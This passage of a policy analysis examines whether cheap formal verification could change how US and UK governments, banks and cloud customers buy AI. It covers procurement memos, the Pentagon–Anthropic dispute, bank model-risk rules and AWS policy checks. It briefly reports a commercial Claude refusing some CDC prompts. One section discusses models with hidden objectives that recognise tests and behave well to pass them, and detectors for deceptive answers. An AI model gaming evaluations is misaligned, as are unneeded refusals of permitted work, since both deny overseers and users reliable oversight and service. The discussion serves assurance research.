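These tasks make the buyer's own staff more important than they were when proof was expensive. The team that spent 20 person-years on seL4 thought carefully about what to prove, so the expense was some evidence that the theorem mattered. A supplier can now produce an impressive number of lines of proof for a trivial property in a few days. Keles, who is optimistic about formal verification, observes that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things and that systems with this label still have bugs. A buyer who cannot read the theorem has no good way to tell which of these a salesperson means.

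Leip points out that the checker and the model of the processor are one-time costs, while the statements about each program are much smaller than the proofs. An independent laboratory could therefore examine the processor model once for many buyers, much as smart card makers reuse a certified chip. Choosing which property to prove is harder to delegate because it depends on the buyer's business. A bank might need only two or three people who can read specifications, but it would need them before it signed the contract.

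### Whether cheap proof makes mandates unnecessary

If proof becomes cheap enough, developers may buy it even when no procurement rule requires it. Some already do. Category Labs has been verifying the riskiest parts of its blockchain since early 2025, and Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* reports that Aave, a blockchain-based lending service, has committed to letting formal verification shape all its major development. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* lists three young companies entering the market as suppliers: Harmonic, which verifies software and hardware; SF-Tensor, which works on programs for Nvidia's chips; and &Truth, which plans to prove AI-generated software correct.

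Developers can also benefit before they have a complete proof, contrary to the complaint of Dodds's clients that a proof offers nothing until the end. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked a model to formalise one of the company's products. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes.

Blockchain companies are unusual, however, because a bug can let a thief take money immediately and in public. Nethermind, which sells verification, estimates that faulty code cost the industry $500 million to $700 million in 2025. Most software companies don't face losses like that. Kleppmann notes that users often bear the cost of bugs, so a developer may skip a proof that would be worthwhile for developers and users combined. The Anthropic and DeepMind projects provide little evidence on this, since both were demonstrations by companies that sell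 AI models, and neither required a customer to pay extra for a proved product.

Requiring proof can help when the total savings exceed the cost but the seller's own savings do not. Suppose proof would save a software company $1 million in losses and save its customers $10 million. At the old cost of $15 million, requiring proof would waste $4 million. At the new cost of $1.5 million, proof would produce a net gain of $9.5 million, but the company still wouldn't buy it to save only $1 million. Customers could offer to pay, but many can't judge whether the proof is any good, and each would prefer that someone else paid. A large buyer with competent staff could solve both problems by making proof a condition of sale. If the company's own savings were $2 million instead, it would pay for the proof without a requirement.

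When proofs are cheap, therefore, companies that bear most of their own losses don't need a mandate, and mandates become affordable for products whose failures mainly hurt customers. In *What Happens When the World is Run on Code No One Understands?*, Shafto, Ono and Kominers (2026) go further and argue that mathematical verification must become a national mission. The case is stronger than it was in the 1980s, when officials waived security requirements because nothing on the market met them. A supplier who could get a proof in a few weeks would find it harder to justify such a waiver.

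Inertia is an obstacle as well as cost. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor warns that organisations may not adopt verified code even when it exists, and expects this inertia to persist for some time. A mandate can overcome inertia, but suppliers can comply without improving much, as they sometimes did with "C2 by '92". If a purchasing rule required only "formal verification", suppliers would have an incentive to prove whatever was easiest.

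## What governments require of AI suppliers, 2021 to 2026

None of the main US government rules for buying AI requires a supplier to prove anything about its product. Agencies ask for documents, test results and signed statements, most of which the supplier produces itself. The Pentagon did drop a leading AI company over one condition, but that condition concerned what the military could use the model for, not evidence that the model was safe.

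### The rise and fall of a signed form

In May 2021, after attackers reached federal agencies through a tampered SolarWinds software update, President Biden ordered the government to raise its security standards for the software it bought. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for agencies, turned this into a procurement requirement in a 2022 memo, M-22-18. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains that agencies had to obtain a "self-attestation" from a software producer before using certain products. The producer signed a standard form declaring that it followed a list of secure development practices.

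The form covered a company's working practices, and the only evidence was the company's own statement. A company that had proved its code correct signed the same form as one that had only scanned its code for known flaws, so the requirement gave nobody a reason to pay for stronger evidence.

The federal software attestation requirement applied across the government from 2024, according to Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026). The Trump administration first withdrew a plan to write the attestation form into the main rulebook for federal purchases, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). OMB's director then ended the requirement on 23 January 2026. *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) called the old processes "unproven and burdensome" and said they put compliance ahead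 of real investment in security and ignored insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and set their own risk-based assurance rules. They may still use the form or ask for a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a product.

Vought's complaint about compliance was fair, and agencies are now free to ask for proofs. But the change makes proofs harder to sell. If one agency wants a proof of memory safety and another wants a proof about access rules, a supplier has to recover the cost of each proof from a single agency's purchases. Morrison Foerster expect the ad hoc approach to increase uncertainty for software companies. The UK Ministry of Defence made a similar change in 2004, letting suppliers choose their evidence, and its staff then struggled to apply the flexible rule.

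### Hidden tests and model cards

OMB has separate rules for AI. The first of the current ones, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), dates from April 2025 and covers contracts that agencies have advertised since the end of that September. It directs agencies to test proposed systems before choosing one, as far as practicable, and to write contracts that let them keep testing afterwards, for example every quarter. An agency that runs its own evaluation must use its own data, which should resemble the system's real work and be inaccessible to the supplier, so that the supplier cannot prepare for the test. Agencies may instead let the supplier do the testing, but must then ask for results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce, if practicable.

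This is the most demanding evidence in any of the federal rules, and it can establish a good deal. Suppose an agency tries an AI system on 1,000 old benefit claims that the supplier has never seen, and the system gets them all right. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a system makes no errors on n past claims, the agency can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 claims. In a programme with two million claims a year, that could still mean up to 6,000 errors annually. The calculation also assumes that future claims will resemble the old ones, which fails if a fraudster searches for a claim that fools the system.

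A proof that the system never pays more than the legal maximum would cover the fraudster's claims too. But the agency also wants to know whether the system reads a doctor's letter correctly, and nobody can write a specification for that, so hidden tests are the right tool for much of the job. M-25-22 allows both. It encourages agencies to make suppliers meet performance standards before deploying a new version, and a contract clause setting those standards could require the supplier to rerun a proof checker. However, the memo exempts national security systems and the intelligence agencies, where the US government's experience of buying formal verification is concentrated.

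The second memo, M-26-04, carries out a July 2025 order by President Trump called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, set out two principles for language models that agencies buy: they must be truthful when users ask for facts, and they must be ideologically neutral. Agencies must ask every supplier for four things:

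- an acceptable use policy;
- a model, system or data card, which is a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model and what risks it found;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles.

An agency that wants more can ask about the model's training, standing instructions and content filters. It can also ask for the results of the supplier's own bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts to ask the same question about opposite political sides. Vought advised agencies to avoid requiring suppliers to disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour.

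Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The bigger difficulty for a seller of proofs is that nobody has a formal definition of "neutral", so a supplier could not prove that its system meets the requirement. Agencies must still write the requirement into contracts, with terms that let them end the contract if the supplier refuses to correct a violation. A supplier could therefore lose its contract over an answer that two officials would judge differently. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

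Departments have been turning these principles into contract language. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter to its purchasing officials in May, and the Pentagon followed with guidance on 20 October. National security systems are exempt, though OMB encourages agencies to apply the principles to them. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates, which cover choosing which documents to request, telling bidders what to submit, and the contract itself. Purchasing officials once copied Orange Book requirements into their requests in much the same way, but they now request documents about truthfulness and neutrality instead of security features or a verified design.

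In January 2026 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, published an AI strategy by its secretary, Pete Hegseth, that gave officials 90 days to establish benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion for purchases (Department of War, 2026). A commentator in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader* agreed that the military needs accurate outputs but asked what objectivity means when a model assesses an adversary's intentions. A benchmark could score a model on questions with known answers, but an adversary's intentions usually become known too late, if at all.

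### AI-written code and reports from frontier companies

The Pentagon's rules for AI-assisted software development, which took effect on 8 September 2026, come closer to addressing proof. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that developers must treat AI-generated code as "unverified input" and put it through the same reviews and security tests as human-written code. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. Development teams must also record which models, versions and significant datasets they used, and include this record in a package of evidence about the software.

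These are sensible precautions, but they make a person's judgement the final check. Suppose an AI agent writes 20,000 lines of security-critical code, along with a machine-checked proof that the code never leaks a key. A reviewer who reads 100 lines an hour would need 200 hours to approve the code, with or without the proof. In aviation, DO-333 lets a proof replace some tests, which gave aircraft makers a reason to pay for proofs. Harper mentions no similar provision in the Pentagon's rules. The Pentagon could add one by letting reviewers read the specification and the trusted base instead of every line the proof covers. In May, its software officials were already drafting levels of formal evidence for contracts.

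Congress has concentrated on the security of AI companies. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 directed the Pentagon to develop security standards for the AI it buys and apply them to contractors. In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed going further. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, explains that their bill would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. These companies would have to report:

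- who has access to their model weights and training;
- security incidents, including theft or sabotage;
- cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted on its own without a prompt.

Suppliers would have to report an incident such as stolen weights within 72 hours, and a serious vulnerability or worrying behaviour within seven days. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

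The Pentagon would learn much more under the bill than it does from a model card, because companies would have to report events they may prefer to keep quiet. It would still depend on the companies' honesty and judgement. For example, the seven days begin when the company discovers that a problem is "material", so a company that is slow to reach that conclusion gets more time.

| Rule | Status in late 2026 | What the supplier provides | Who checks it |
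|---|---|---|---|
| Software attestation form | Optional since January 2026 | A signed statement about its development practices | Any agency that still asks for it |
| M-25-22 | In force | Access for testing, or its own test results | The agency, using data hidden from the supplier, or the supplier under the agency's supervision |
| M-26-04 | In force until December 2027 | Usage policy, model card, user guides and a channel for complaints; sometimes bias test results | The agency reads the documents; the supplier runs the bias tests |
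| Pentagon templates, October 2026 | In force | The documents that M-26-04 describes | Contracting and programme staff |
| Pentagon rules on AI-written software, September 2026 | In force | Reviewed and tested code, with a record of the AI used | The development team and the military organisation it works for |
| Banks–Gillibrand bill | Proposed | Reports on security, incidents and model behaviour | The company certifies them; the Pentagon receives them |

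European rules require more documentation but not proof. The EU's AI Act will require suppliers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep records and, in most cases, assess their own compliance. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the first of these duties to December 2027. A network of public buyers backed by the European Commission has published optional model contract clauses for public authorities, with similar requirements. In the UK, central government departments must publish records of the algorithmic tools they use, so buyers as well as sellers have a duty to disclose.

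### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, that the Pentagon gave Anthropic in July 2025 after the company passed an 18-month vetting to work on Top Secret projects. The terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

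That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's platform for giving staff AI tools. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Hegseth's January strategy then required an "any lawful use" clause in all the department's contracts for AI services.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that their concerns were understandable. But he said the Pentagon had other vendors, who would never hold a veto over it. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to the Pentagon's terms. It refused, and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

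The Pentagon argues that a supplier should not decide which lawful military operations its product may support. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues for the America First Policy Institute that a vendor that keeps such control creates uncertainty in operations that depend on it. A supplier's safeguards had already hindered a civilian agency in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and the court found no sign of malice or negligence.

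Anthropic argued that it knew how its models fail. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), the company's lawyer says that a government that dislikes a model can choose not to buy it.

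Courts reached different results on the government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief that the government had designated it under two laws, so two courts heard the cases. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had no basis for the designation under the first law. It accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI vendor it likes. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for it, with one judge dissenting. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes an earlier order in which the same court weighed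 financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

Without waiting for the rulings, the Pentagon announced agreements in May with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to run their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by 10 September, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes Michael as saying that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whoever made it.

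The Pentagon can therefore enforce a condition on a frontier AI company when it wants to. It did so without the waivers that undermined the Orange Book, and within about seven months it replaced a model that other contractors had built into their systems. This weakens the argument that government has never required proof from AI suppliers because it lacks the power to. But a company can accept "any lawful use" by signing a contract, and eight were willing to sign. If the condition had been proof that a frontier model was safe, no company could have met it, and the Pentagon would have had nobody to switch to.

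The Pentagon first justified the designation mainly by claiming that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models after delivery. It later dropped this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, leaving only the argument that it did not "trust" the company. A defence buyer might be able to get proof that a supplier has no such access. Whether a supplier can reach into a classified system depends on networks and access rules, and proofs about seL4 and data diodes have settled similar questions. With a proof that nothing outside the network could change the model, the Pentagon would not have had to trust Anthropic on that point. The proof would not have addressed its other worry, that a supplier might build unwanted behaviour into a model before delivery.

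### What a $200 million contract can buy

In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with four frontier AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. The table compares several government spending figures with that revenue. The last row uses an estimate from Open Contracting Partnership's *Is your government ready to buy AI?* that US agencies committed $5.6 billion to AI projects between 2022 and 2024.

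| Spending | Amount per year | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One Pentagon ceiling, all in one year | $200 million | 0.4% |
| One ceiling, spread over two years | $100 million | 0.2% |
| All four ceilings, spread over two years | $400 million | 0.8% |
| All federal AI commitments, 2022 to 2024 average | $1.9 billion | 3.7% |

Even these percentages overstate the government's importance as a customer, because a ceiling is the most it may spend and the $5.6 billion covered many suppliers and kinds of AI. Vincent names the eight companies in the May 2026 agreements but doesn't give the agreements' values, so the Pentagon's share may have grown since, though it would have to grow a great deal to matter much to a company of OpenAI's size. Lipner's conclusion about the Orange Book, that the government was too small a market to change how vendors built products, applies even more strongly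 to frontier models.

Suppliers gain more than revenue from government work. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting and offered separate models for national security users, a lot of effort for work worth at most 0.4% of sales at a company like OpenAI. The government can also put pressure on a company through government contractors. Hegseth's ban on their dealings with Anthropic threatened far more business than the $200 million agreement, but the California court held that the ban went beyond what the law allows. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association, warns that the later appeals ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a supply chain risk. A government that wants companies to invest in proofs for years would do better with a predictable rule than with such a threat.

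The sums are quite different if the government wants a proved component instead of a proved model. In the earlier invented example, a first proof and its upkeep over five releases cost $15 million, or $1.5 million if AI cuts the cost tenfold. That is 7.5% or 0.75% of the ceiling of one Pentagon contract. A gate on an agent's actions also sits outside the model, so the Pentagon could buy it from a specialist without asking OpenAI or Google to change how they train their models.

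Smaller public buyers cannot do this alone. The UK awarded 521 public contracts for AI in 2025, worth £1.17 billion, or about £2.2 million each. Even the cheaper proof would cost about half as much as an average contract. *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI* (Royall, 2025) describes how San Antonio officials ran nearly 30 trials of AI and other technology, wrote requirements based on the results and then found that one city had too little market leverage to make them work. Royall proposes that cities buy together through a single contract, as they already do for staplers and cloud services. Cities could then also share the cost of one proof, if they could agree on the specification.

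### Who in government could judge a proof

The US government employs people who can read a formal specification. DARPA has funded proofs for years, and the NSA once evaluated A1 systems. These experts mostly work in research and security agencies, but contracting offices elsewhere buy much of the government's AI.

Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird (2024), in *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse*, interviewed current and former officials, among others, for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. They concluded that individual agencies lacked the capacity to evaluate AI vendors properly and depended on the vendors for help. Agencies were also poorly equipped to monitor a system after signing the contract, when a supplier would have to repair its proof for each new release.

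The problem has probably become worse at the Pentagon. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a legal commentary on Hegseth's January strategy, argues that retirements, buyouts and layoffs are depleting the purchasing workforce just as the strategy gives officials more power to waive requirements. An official who cannot tell whether a product meets a requirement may waive the requirement or accept whatever the supplier offers.

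M-25-22 tells agencies to assemble a team for each AI purchase, and suggests experts in purchasing, computing, cybersecurity, privacy, civil rights, budgets and law. It doesn't mention experts in formal verification, but not every agency needs one. A few specialists could write and review specifications for common needs, such as a gate that blocks payments above a limit, and other agencies could reuse them. The online repository that the memo created for sharing contract clauses would be a natural place to keep these specifications.

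Some agencies may not need a proved gate yet, because an office that uses a chatbot only to draft text has no actions for a gate to block. One official told Vincent in September 2026 that GenAI.mil gave outside programs no access and did not let the official build agents. Other staff may have had more freedom, since a Pentagon team was training sailors to build agents in July 2026.

### Should buyers do a regulator's work?

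Supporters of using government buying power think agencies' shortage of skills can be fixed. Quay-de la Vallee and colleagues want agencies to hire and train more people, use independent auditors and develop certifications for AI like the one cloud services need before agencies can use them. Tomei and colleagues compare purchasing standards to a US procedure for medical devices, in which a manufacturer gets quicker approval by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. An AI company that met a set benchmark could similarly get easier access to government contracts. Tomei and colleagues also credit NASA's strict requirements for the Apollo missions with advances in electronics and software that later spread to civilian products. But NASA also paid for the development and had engineers who could judge the results, which makes Apollo a less encouraging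 precedent.

Open Contracting Partnership's *Procuring AI is a risky activity* gives three reasons why public buyers should not have to set standards for AI. They lack the technical skill, they don't have a regulator's position and powers, and industry can step in with standards that suit its own interests and then assess itself against them. The article compares AI with toys, whose paint a school doesn't test because independent laboratories have already done so. A laboratory can certify paint without knowing which toy it will go on, but the risks of an AI system depend on its use. The article therefore calls for regulation and outside oversight. It doubts that private AI auditors would solve the problem, since buyers would have to work out which auditors to trust.

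M-26-04 supports much of this criticism, because suppliers choose their own bias tests and report their own results. Machine-checked proof would make self-assessment less risky, because a buyer can rerun the checker, but a supplier could still steer the buyer towards a property that is easy to prove. A laboratory can certify a proof checker or a processor model for many uses, like the paint in the toy comparison, but a rule about benefit claims depends on the particular job.

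Regulators may face a harder problem than buyers do. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) reviews 21 governance documents, including laws and guidelines. It argues that many now assume there is evidence that an AI system has no hidden objectives or will not escape control, but the usual evidence comes from watching how the system behaves in tests. A model with hidden objectives that recognises a test and behaves well can produce the same results as a model without them.

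Bayes' rule makes the argument precise. After a model passes a test, the odds that it has a hidden objective are

new odds = old odds × P(pass | hidden objective) ÷ P(pass | no hidden objective)

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and 99% of harmless models pass the evaluator's test. If only 20% of models with hidden objectives pass, a pass lowers that chance to about 2%. If 98% of them pass because they recognise the test, a pass lowers it only to 9.9%. Running more tests of the same kind barely helps if the same models recognise those as well.

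Seth and Sankarapu rank the access that each document's evidence seems to require and the access that outside evaluators normally get, and call the difference an "audit gap". They acknowledge that the rankings involve judgement. They also accept that behavioural tests are adequate for many properties, including bias, so their argument doesn't count against the tests that M-26-04 suggests. The argument is more relevant to laws such as California's SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risks but leaves out the independent checks that an earlier bill included.

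To narrow the gap, they want evaluators to examine a model's internal workings. In one experiment they cite, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Such detectors need access to the model's internals, which M-26-04 discourages agencies from demanding. Their evidence is also statistical, so they cannot prove that a model has no hidden objective. For now, a buyer who wants proof must seek it in the controls around the model.

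## What banks, cloud customers and regulated industries pay for, 2023 to 2026

Banks ought to be good customers for verified AI, because a wrong payment costs them money immediately and the larger ones employ specialists to find mistakes in mathematical models. They had no use for the Orange Book's clearance rules, but a bank whose AI agents can move money needs limits on what those agents do. So far, there is no request for proof in the main US and UK supervisory texts or in the best-known appeal from a large bank to its suppliers. Some AWS customers pay for a form of formal verification as one feature of a larger service.

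### How a bank checks a model

Banks rely on models to estimate such things as how many borrowers will default. A bank that trusts a bad estimate may lend too much, so supervisors expect it to have its models checked by experts who can be objective about them. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which two other US agencies issued jointly, divides this validation into three parts:

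- **Conceptual soundness:** validators examine whether the design, assumptions and data make sense.
- **Outcomes analysis:** they compare the model's predictions with what happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** they keep checking as customers, products and markets change.

Suppose a model predicts that 2% of a bank's 10,000 borrowers, or 200, will default, and 300 do. If defaults were independent, chance would usually move the total by only about 14 in either direction, so the model would almost certainly be wrong. But in a recession, defaults aren't independent, and the validators would have to decide whether the model had failed or the economy had changed.

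The guidance never mentions proof, and a proof would not help them much with a model of this kind. It could establish that the code computes the formula correctly, but not that the formula describes the borrowers.

Models that a bank buys from a supplier are harder to check than those it builds itself. The Federal Reserve accepts that a supplier may keep its code, data or method secret, but still expects the bank to understand the design and monitor the results. A bank that wanted a proof would need to see at least the specification and confirm that the proof applied to the program it received.

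### What the US guidance leaves out

A proof would be more useful for the controls around an AI agent, but the US guidance covers neither the agent nor the controls. *Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) sent to the national banks it supervises, excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, because such software doesn't count as a model.

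If a bank ran the refund agent, the language model would fall under the first exclusion and the gate under the second. A validator following the guidance would have no particular reason to ask for a proof about the gate or give the bank credit for one, though the agencies say a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out.

The guidance is also weak as a procurement requirement. It is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, argues that the guidance's 2011 predecessor worked more like a rule in practice. The agencies promised to ask the industry about generative and agentic AI, but that request was still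 only planned in July 2026, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

Banks had been lobbying for lighter checks. In October 2025 the Consumer Bankers Association (2025) asked the government for clearer, risk-based guidance, and for better-informed agency staff who would have fewer "ungrounded concerns about AI use". Banks are unlikely to ask supervisors to require proofs when they think those supervisors already worry too much.

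By mid-2026, US bank examiners were asking about AI governance, supplier risk and kill switches in every routine examination, according to Tolomia (2026) in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, got their own list of questions, documents and risk tiers in September, according to Pape (2026) in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

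On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for "super intelligence", the term it now uses for AI. It applies to the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. Its assurance section covers testing, documentation, supplier risk and internal audit. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no requirements for banks.

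Two of the framework's ideas would still help a seller of proofs. The OCC grades an AI system by the harm it could do rather than its sophistication, so a simple agent that can start payments may rate as riskier than an advanced model that only drafts memos. The OCC also suggests that a bank write down which actions an agent may take, who may invoke it and when a person must step in. Such a list is close to a specification for a gate. A bank that has written "no payment above $10,000 without approval" for its examiner could give the same sentence to a supplier and ask for a proof that the gate enforces it.

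### The UK: a firmer rule, and doubts about the usual checks

The UK's rule has more force. In *SS1/23* (2023), the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets out five principles for managing model risk. They apply to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. The statement took effect in May 2024, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says it has "enforcement bite". In April 2026, the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) extended it to those banks' stress-test models.

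SS1/23 has no exemption for generative AI. It is technology-neutral but deliberately includes factors relevant to AI, according to a letter from the regulators to ministers reported by Financial Institutions News. The PRA also expects banks to consider applying similar discipline to complex rule-based methods that affect important decisions. A UK bank therefore has more reason than a US one to validate a gate, though the PRA doesn't require it to do so by proof.

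Banks' own validators have different requirements. *Ensuring Trust in GenAI* (Kalantzaki, 2025) lists two new ones that Virgin Money set for AI models, which must be explainable and perform reliably under varied conditions. Explainability is hard to check. In *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), the PRA warned banks that the common tools for explaining a model assume its inputs are unrelated. A borrower's income and credit limit usually rise together, so a tool that treats them as independent may attribute the model's output to the wrong one. When PRA researchers tested several such tools on data whose real drivers they knew, some unimportant inputs were ranked among the most important.

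The PRA also found that banks tested models on clean data and then used them on messy data, and that checking every six months might not be often enough for a model that keeps adjusting itself. It suggested fallback models and, in extreme cases, kill switches. A kill switch is a fairly good subject for proof, since "after the switch is thrown, no further payment goes out" is an exact statement about conventional software, though the PRA did not propose proving it.

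Heads of model risk at ten banks and building societies told Oliver Wyman (2025) that early AI projects had exposed gaps in how they listed, monitored and validated models. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), several firms thought traditional validation would become unworkable as generative AI spread, because nobody can follow how such a model turns inputs into outputs. They wanted more testing and monitoring, and guardrails on the whole system's behaviour.

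This is the most encouraging evidence from the banking sector, because guardrails are the part of an AI product that a supplier can prove something about. Several firms also suggested that the Bank of England bring banks and technology companies together to agree minimum standards for AI suppliers. Others expected the market to produce such standards eventually. Neither group asked for proof, and most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI.

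The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers, lets firms try out AI under its Live Testing and Supercharged Sandbox schemes. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) draws on both schemes for its examples of good and poor practice.

### JPMorgan's letter and the rules of a trading venue

A large bank could set its own terms without waiting for a supervisor. Patrick Opet, JPMorgan's chief information security officer, came close to doing so in *An open letter to third-party suppliers* (Opet, 2025). He complained that software companies rush out features and neglect security. The bank had cut off some suppliers after security breaches. Opet gave the example of an AI calendar tool connected to a company's email, where an attacker who compromises the tool gets the same access.

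Opet wanted "continuous, demonstrable evidence that controls are working effectively" in place of annual compliance checks. A proof that reruns after every change, like the ones Galois wrote for AWS, would fit that description well, but so would automated tests or a live feed of security logs, which are both cheaper. The letter doesn't mention formal verification and sets no contract terms. Wired-Gov's *Infrastructure for Trust* (2025) reported that JPMorgan now required suppliers to document their training data and fairness assessments, but Opet's letter contains no such requirement. The letter is a statement of interest from a very large customer, and suppliers could reasonably wait to see whether the bank's contracts changed.

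Trading rules are a better fit for proof than most banking software because regulators already write them precisely. US rules generally ban orders priced in fractions of a cent for shares that trade at $1 or more. In January 2015 UBS paid $14.4 million to settle charges about its private trading venue, which had accepted such orders. If *p* is the price in dollars, the specification for the venue is that every order it accepts satisfies

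p ≥ 1 ⇒ 100p is a whole number

A solver can search the venue's rules for an order that breaks this requirement, much as AWS searches access policies for unwanted access. Aesthetic Integration, a start-up now called Imandra, used the UBS case to show how its software would do this, and later that year UBS gave it first prize in an innovation contest. A prize costs a bank far less than a contract, and the fine had given UBS a reason to be interested. Still, the prize shows that a bank's technical staff could see the value of such a check after the lack of one had cost the bank money.

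### How AWS checks a chatbot's answer against a policy

Amazon announced Automated Reasoning checks in December 2024 and made them generally available in August 2025. They are the commercial version of the method behind ARC, the system that translates text into logic. A bank can use them to check whether a chatbot's answer agrees with the bank's policy.

The customer first uploads the policy document. AWS accepts up to 122,880 tokens at a time, or roughly 100 pages, and uses a language model to turn the text into variables and logical rules. Suppose a savings account has no closing fee if the customer has held it for at least 12 months or is at least 65. With *h* for the months held, *a* for the customer's age and *W* for "the bank waives the fee", the rule is

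W ⇔ (h ≥ 12 ∨ a ≥ 65)

The customer then tests the rules with sample questions and answers. Since November 2025, the service has also been able to write test questions itself (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation*, 2025).

When the chatbot is in use, a language model translates each exchange into facts and claims. For example, if someone writes, "I'm 70 and opened my account nine months ago. Is there a fee?" and the chatbot answers that there isn't, the translation contains two facts, a = 70 and h = 9, and one claim, *W*. A solver then checks whether the claim can be true, and whether it can be false, given the rules and the facts.

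| Can the claim be true? | Can it be false? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The answer follows from the policy |
| No | Yes | The answer contradicts the policy |
| Yes | Yes | The facts don't settle the question |
| No | No | The facts contradict the rules, or the rules contradict one another |

Here the claim cannot be false, so the answer passes. If the customer hadn't mentioned being 70, the claim could be true or false, because the fee would depend on the missing age. The service returns the result with the rules it used, and the bank's software then shows the answer, has the chatbot rewrite it or calls a person.

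The solver makes no mistakes in this example, but errors can enter before it starts. The language model may write "more than 12 months" instead of "at least 12", which gives the wrong result for someone who has held the account for exactly a year. It may turn "I opened it last winter" into the wrong number of months. The bank may have uploaded last year's policy. An answer can also contain a claim that the rules don't cover, such as a promise that the money will arrive tomorrow.

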